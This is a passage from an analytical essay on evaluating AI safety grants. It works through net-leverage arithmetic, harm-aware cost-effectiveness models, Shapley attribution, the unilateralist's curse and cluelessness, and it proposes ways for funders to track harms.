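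If harm also cancelled 60% of research's benefit, as it does for advocacy in the example, net leverage would return to 5, because (5 − 3) / (1 − 0.6) = 5. Harm lowers advocacy's leverage only when it cancels a larger share of advocacy's benefits than of research's. To show that funders should prefer research, critics therefore have to compare the harms of both.

Field-building inherits much of its harm from the research it produces. Suppose a dollar of field-building leads to *m* dollars' worth of direct research and also does some extra harm *X*, for example by sending recruits to capabilities teams. Then

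net leverage = *m* − *X* / (*Bd* − *Hd*)

If *m* is 5 and *X* is 1, net leverage is 4 when research does no harm and 3 when its harm cancels half its benefit. Any extra harm from recruiting reduces net leverage more when research does less good on balance.

The ratio is misleading if research does net harm. With benefits of 5 and 1 and harms of 7 and 2, the formula gives (5 − 7) / (1 − 2) = 2, which looks like decent leverage, but a donor would do better to fund neither. An evaluator should therefore publish the numerator and denominator as well as the result.

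### Models of field-building and models of harm

The Center for AI Safety has the most detailed public models of field-building. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each unit is a year of work by an average research scientist on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool). The model multiplies the number of participants by their chances of becoming researchers, their ability, the relevance of their work and several other factors, then subtracts the research they would have done without the program.

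These results favor field-building less than most leverage estimates do. Per $1 million, a university student group produced 140 research years, undergraduate research stipends produced 340, and a fellowship for high school students produced 4.7, though the fellowship also had aims that the model ignored. Directly funding a very talented scientist produced 170, and funding a PhD student produced 35. The student group therefore has a leverage of about 0.8 relative to the scientist and 4 relative to the PhD student, while the stipends have a leverage of 2 and nearly 10, respectively. The choice of comparison changes the estimate as much as a fairly large harm would.

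The lowest value the post describes for anyone's research is zero, for work with little relevance to safety. A student who joins a team building stronger AI models would therefore count the same as one who leaves the field. The post's model can include the loss when a program draws people away from useful research, but not any harm they do afterwards.

The missing negative effects would be easy to add to a leverage estimate. In the post's simplest example, a $200,000 program gives each of ten undergraduates a 2% chance of a 58-year career in safety research, or 11.6 research years in total. Suppose the program also raises each student's chance of an equally long capabilities career by one percentage point, and that a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety research does good. The total then falls by half, to 5.8 years. If capabilities work does twice as much harm,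 the total falls to zero.

The effect of an unmeasured harm on the estimate also depends on when the harm occurs. Before adjustments, the model's result for the stipend scheme was 18,000 research years per $1 million. The model then adjusted for people's productivity over their careers, for people leaving AI, and for an assumed 20% loss in the value of research with each year of delay. Together, these adjustments removed 98% of the benefit. They would shrink the harm from future capabilities researchers in much the same way, but not the harm from hype this year. An immediate harm equal to 2% of the unadjusted benefit would therefore cancel all of the program's remaining benefit.

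Rethink Priorities released a model in 2023 that allows for harm. It compares global health, animal welfare and work to prevent human extinction by drawing 150,000 random combinations of its uncertain inputs. In some draws a project prevents an extinction, in many it changes nothing, and in a few it causes one. The model's default settings include a "nontrivial chance" that AI projects raise the risk. When Rethink Priorities counted the distant future, the average result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

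The model draws each input separately, and Rethink Priorities warns that hidden links between inputs could reverse the model's results. The same problem affects the worked example. Suppose half of all projects have little influence, with a benefit of 1 unit and a harm of 6 if they backfire, and the other half have a lot, with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 54. The average benefit is still 5 and the average harm from a backfire is still 30. If every project has a 10% chance of backfiring, net leverage is 2, as before. But if the chance is 2% for the minor projects and 18% for the influential ones, the average chance is still 10%, yet expected harm rises to 4.92 and net leverage falls to 0.08. A program should therefore look hardest for harm among its few most influential alumni.

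Another Rethink Priorities report from 2023 shows how much the chance of harm matters. It describes 12 hypothetical ways of spending $100 million on reducing existential risk, and gives each a chance of having any effect, a chance that the effect is good, and sizes for its good and bad effects. Two of the scenarios differ only in the chance that an effect, if there is one, is harmful. The estimated gain is 188 healthy years of life per $1,000 when that chance is 10%, and 88 when it is 45%.

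The second project is still a good one for a donor who cares only about the average outcome. But the report also considers donors who are somewhat averse to wasting their money or making things worse. With even slight aversion, every scenario with a 45% chance of harm became worse than doing nothing, while scenarios with a 10% chance could still be better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion.

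In the report, a backfire is never larger than the corresponding success, and the chance of a good effect is always at least 55%. Even if every backfire were as large as a success, projects that had an effect would produce an average gain of at least a tenth of a success. These assumptions guarantee positive averages, so the averages can't be used to judge whether AI safety work does net harm. The critics' main charges are about rare backfires much larger than a typical success.

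Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later model that divides money among charitable funds. It can penalise a fund for possible negative effects, and it can discount effects so distant that no one can say whether they are good or bad. But like the other models that allow for harm, it leaves out work to expand the number of people in a field. The main model of field-building doesn't allow for harm. The difficult part of combining the two kinds of model would be choosing the numbers.

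### The next dollar and the average dollar

Because the race between AI companies has already started, the next grant may do much less harm than past grants did on average. Suppose past field-building did 5 units of good and 4 of harm per dollar, and only a twentieth of that harm could happen again. The next dollar then does 0.2 units of harm. If its benefits have also fallen to 2 units, because the best opportunities tend to be funded first, net leverage is 1.8. Updating only the harm would give an estimate of 4.8.

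Michael Dickens makes a similar distinction for advocacy in a review of neglected AI projects that Rethink Priorities commissioned. He believes much past advocacy backfired because it told people AI was important, which encouraged them to build it. He thinks this was predictable and avoidable, and that advocates should say that AI is risky instead. In the worked example, a message that cut the chance of a backfire from 10% to 3% would raise net leverage from 2 to 4.1. If Landau-Taylor is right that warnings act as advertising, no such message exists.

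Harm per dollar can also grow with the budget. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders gave top priority to advocacy, policy and governance, so advocacy may soon have much more money. The tenth group to ask for a meeting might add little, or it might irritate a legislator who is tired of such requests. If net leverage falls from 5 to 3, the benefit may have fallen by 2 units or the harm may have risen by 2. A funder would spend less in the first case and change how groups coordinate in the second. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its current model doesn't distinguish between these cases.

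### Counting one event many times

Many people and grants contributed to the founding of OpenAI. If ten of them were all necessary and the founding did 300 units of harm, each is correctly assigned all 300 units, because without it the harm would not have happened. Adding these together gives 3,000 units, ten times the actual harm. Adding separate estimates can just as easily undercount the total. In the earlier example of three safety-minded groups developing the same technique, their separate estimates accounted for only three months of a two-year speedup.

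One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that splits a joint result among the people who produced it. Each group's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the groups could have joined. In that example, the January group gets 10.5 months, the April group 7.5 and the July group 6. These shares add up to the full 24 months, and each group bears part of the blame even though the others also contributed.

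The Shapley value is useful for judging a movement's record, but a funder choosing a grant still needs to know what would happen without the grant. If four other groups are certain to do the same thing, funding a fifth group changes little, whatever its share of the blame. Evaluators can use both the Shapley value and the counterfactual estimate as long as they don't mix them. They also have to divide benefits the same way they divide harms, or the comparison fails the test of symmetric attribution.

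### The unilateralist's curse

A single group can cause some harms on its own, such as by publishing a dangerous idea or staging a stunt that makes officials distrust the whole field. Suppose ten groups consider such an act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them acts is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

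A funder who assesses the ten groups one at a time would see a 10% risk in each and might accept it every time. If the act does 30 units of harm and can do that harm only once, the expected harm from all ten groups is about 19.5 units. Adding up 3 units for each group would give 30, because that method counts the harm more than once when several groups act.

Rethink Priorities notes that a single bad action can damage related projects. It thinks this concern is probably most relevant to AI grantmakers, because many AI policy groups are trying to influence the same governments. Groups that work independently, such as clinics in different countries, are much less exposed to one another's mistakes.

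The remedy is for groups to give weight to one another's judgment. If no group acts until one other independently agrees, the chance of a harmful act falls from 65% to 26%, and if two others must agree, it falls to 7%. Requiring agreement would also block some good ideas that only one group recognises, and it works much less well if the groups share friends, funders and assumptions, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A funder can apply the same reasoning to a proposal that several others have already turned down, because their refusals are evidence about the proposal.

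### When even the sign is unknown

For some effects, nobody can say whether they are good or bad overall. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is born a century from now, but you have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor. Greaves argues that simple cases like this are not a problem, because you can treat the possibilities as cancelling out. In a complex case, you have good reasons to expect benefit, good reasons to expect harm, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

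Much AI policy looks like a complex case. In an interview quoted in *Quotes*, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner says that a small number of AI companies would be easier to regulate and could coordinate better, but that concentrating that much power has historically turned out very badly. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth and adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad seizure of power by people. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the policy lowers total risk by four percentage points. If it is 0.1%, the policy raises total risk by almost one point. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that equally well-informed people give estimates across that whole range.

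DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can call an AI safety project good or bad on average without making an arbitrary choice, and adds that people should also allow for effects they haven't discovered yet. Karnofsky still works on AI safety and is excited about it, but he suspects that the odds of any such work doing good are "worse than 51/49". If a project has a 51% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 5 units of harm, its average benefit is 0.1 units, so an estimate that assumed success would be 50 times too high. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, is a little more optimistic and guesses, with very little confidence, that there is about a 60% chance that AI safety work has been net positive. At those odds, the work does good on average only if the harm in the bad case is less than 1.5 times the benefit in the good case.

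None of this by itself favours research over advocacy. If research also had a 51% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, its average benefit would be 0.02 and advocacy's leverage would still be 5. Both would look much worse than a charity that hands out bed nets, though the charity's distant effects are uncertain too.

*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020) considers the maximality rule, which permits any option unless another is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. In the worked example, suppose that reasonable estimates of the chance of a 30-unit backfire range from 5% to 20%. Net leverage then lies between 3.5 and −1, so the rule permits both advocacy and research. If better evidence narrows the range to between 5% and 12%, leverage is at least 1.4 and the rule requires choosing advocacy over research. Mogensen concludes that many of effective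 altruism's priority rankings are hard to reconcile with the rule.

Philosophers still disagree about how far the problem extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation can help. A cause is sensitive if a small change in the circumstances would have stopped it from having its effect. A course that teaches someone to train language models is a fairly insensitive cause of their skills, but a very sensitive cause of a company they start ten years later with someone they happened to meet there. Evaluators can measure effects like the gain in skills fairly well, so they could at least start with those.

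### What evaluators could record

Training programs could record, for at least ten years, where each participant works, on which team, and whether that team mainly works on safety or on making models more capable. They could then compare participants with narrowly rejected applicants, the test suggested earlier for MATS. If 9% of participants and 4% of rejected applicants ended up in capabilities work, a study would need about 380 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, so most programs would have to pool several years of applicants or share data. The results could replace the guesses about capabilities recruits in calculations like the MATS break-even.

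Campaigners could pay an independent pollster to ask the same people the same question about AI rules before and after a campaign, both where it ran and where it did not, and report the answers by party. If Republican support falls from 79% to 73% in the states with a campaign and from 79% to 77% elsewhere, the campaign probably caused four points of the drop and national politics the other two. Also measuring the change among Democrats would show whether the campaign gained support overall while making the issue more partisan.

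Funders could write down forecasts of harm before they make a grant. A useful forecast gives the probability of an event that someone can check, such as "a graduate of this program will found a company that trains frontier models within five years", and a rough estimate of the harm it would cause. People outside the funder should make some of the forecasts, since a grantmaker who wants to approve a grant has a reason to guess low. Written forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards that a disaster was obvious or that nobody could have foreseen it.

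A funder can learn very little about its accuracy from one grant's forecast, but a large funder makes enough grants to check its forecasts as a group. If it makes 200 grants and forecasts a 5% chance of some specified harm from each, it should expect about ten cases. If 25 occur, the harm was two and a half times as common as it forecast. The rarest and largest harms will seldom appear in this record, so funders should also forecast the steps that lead up to them, such as a graduate raising money to train large models or a party's leaders starting to attack a safety group by name.
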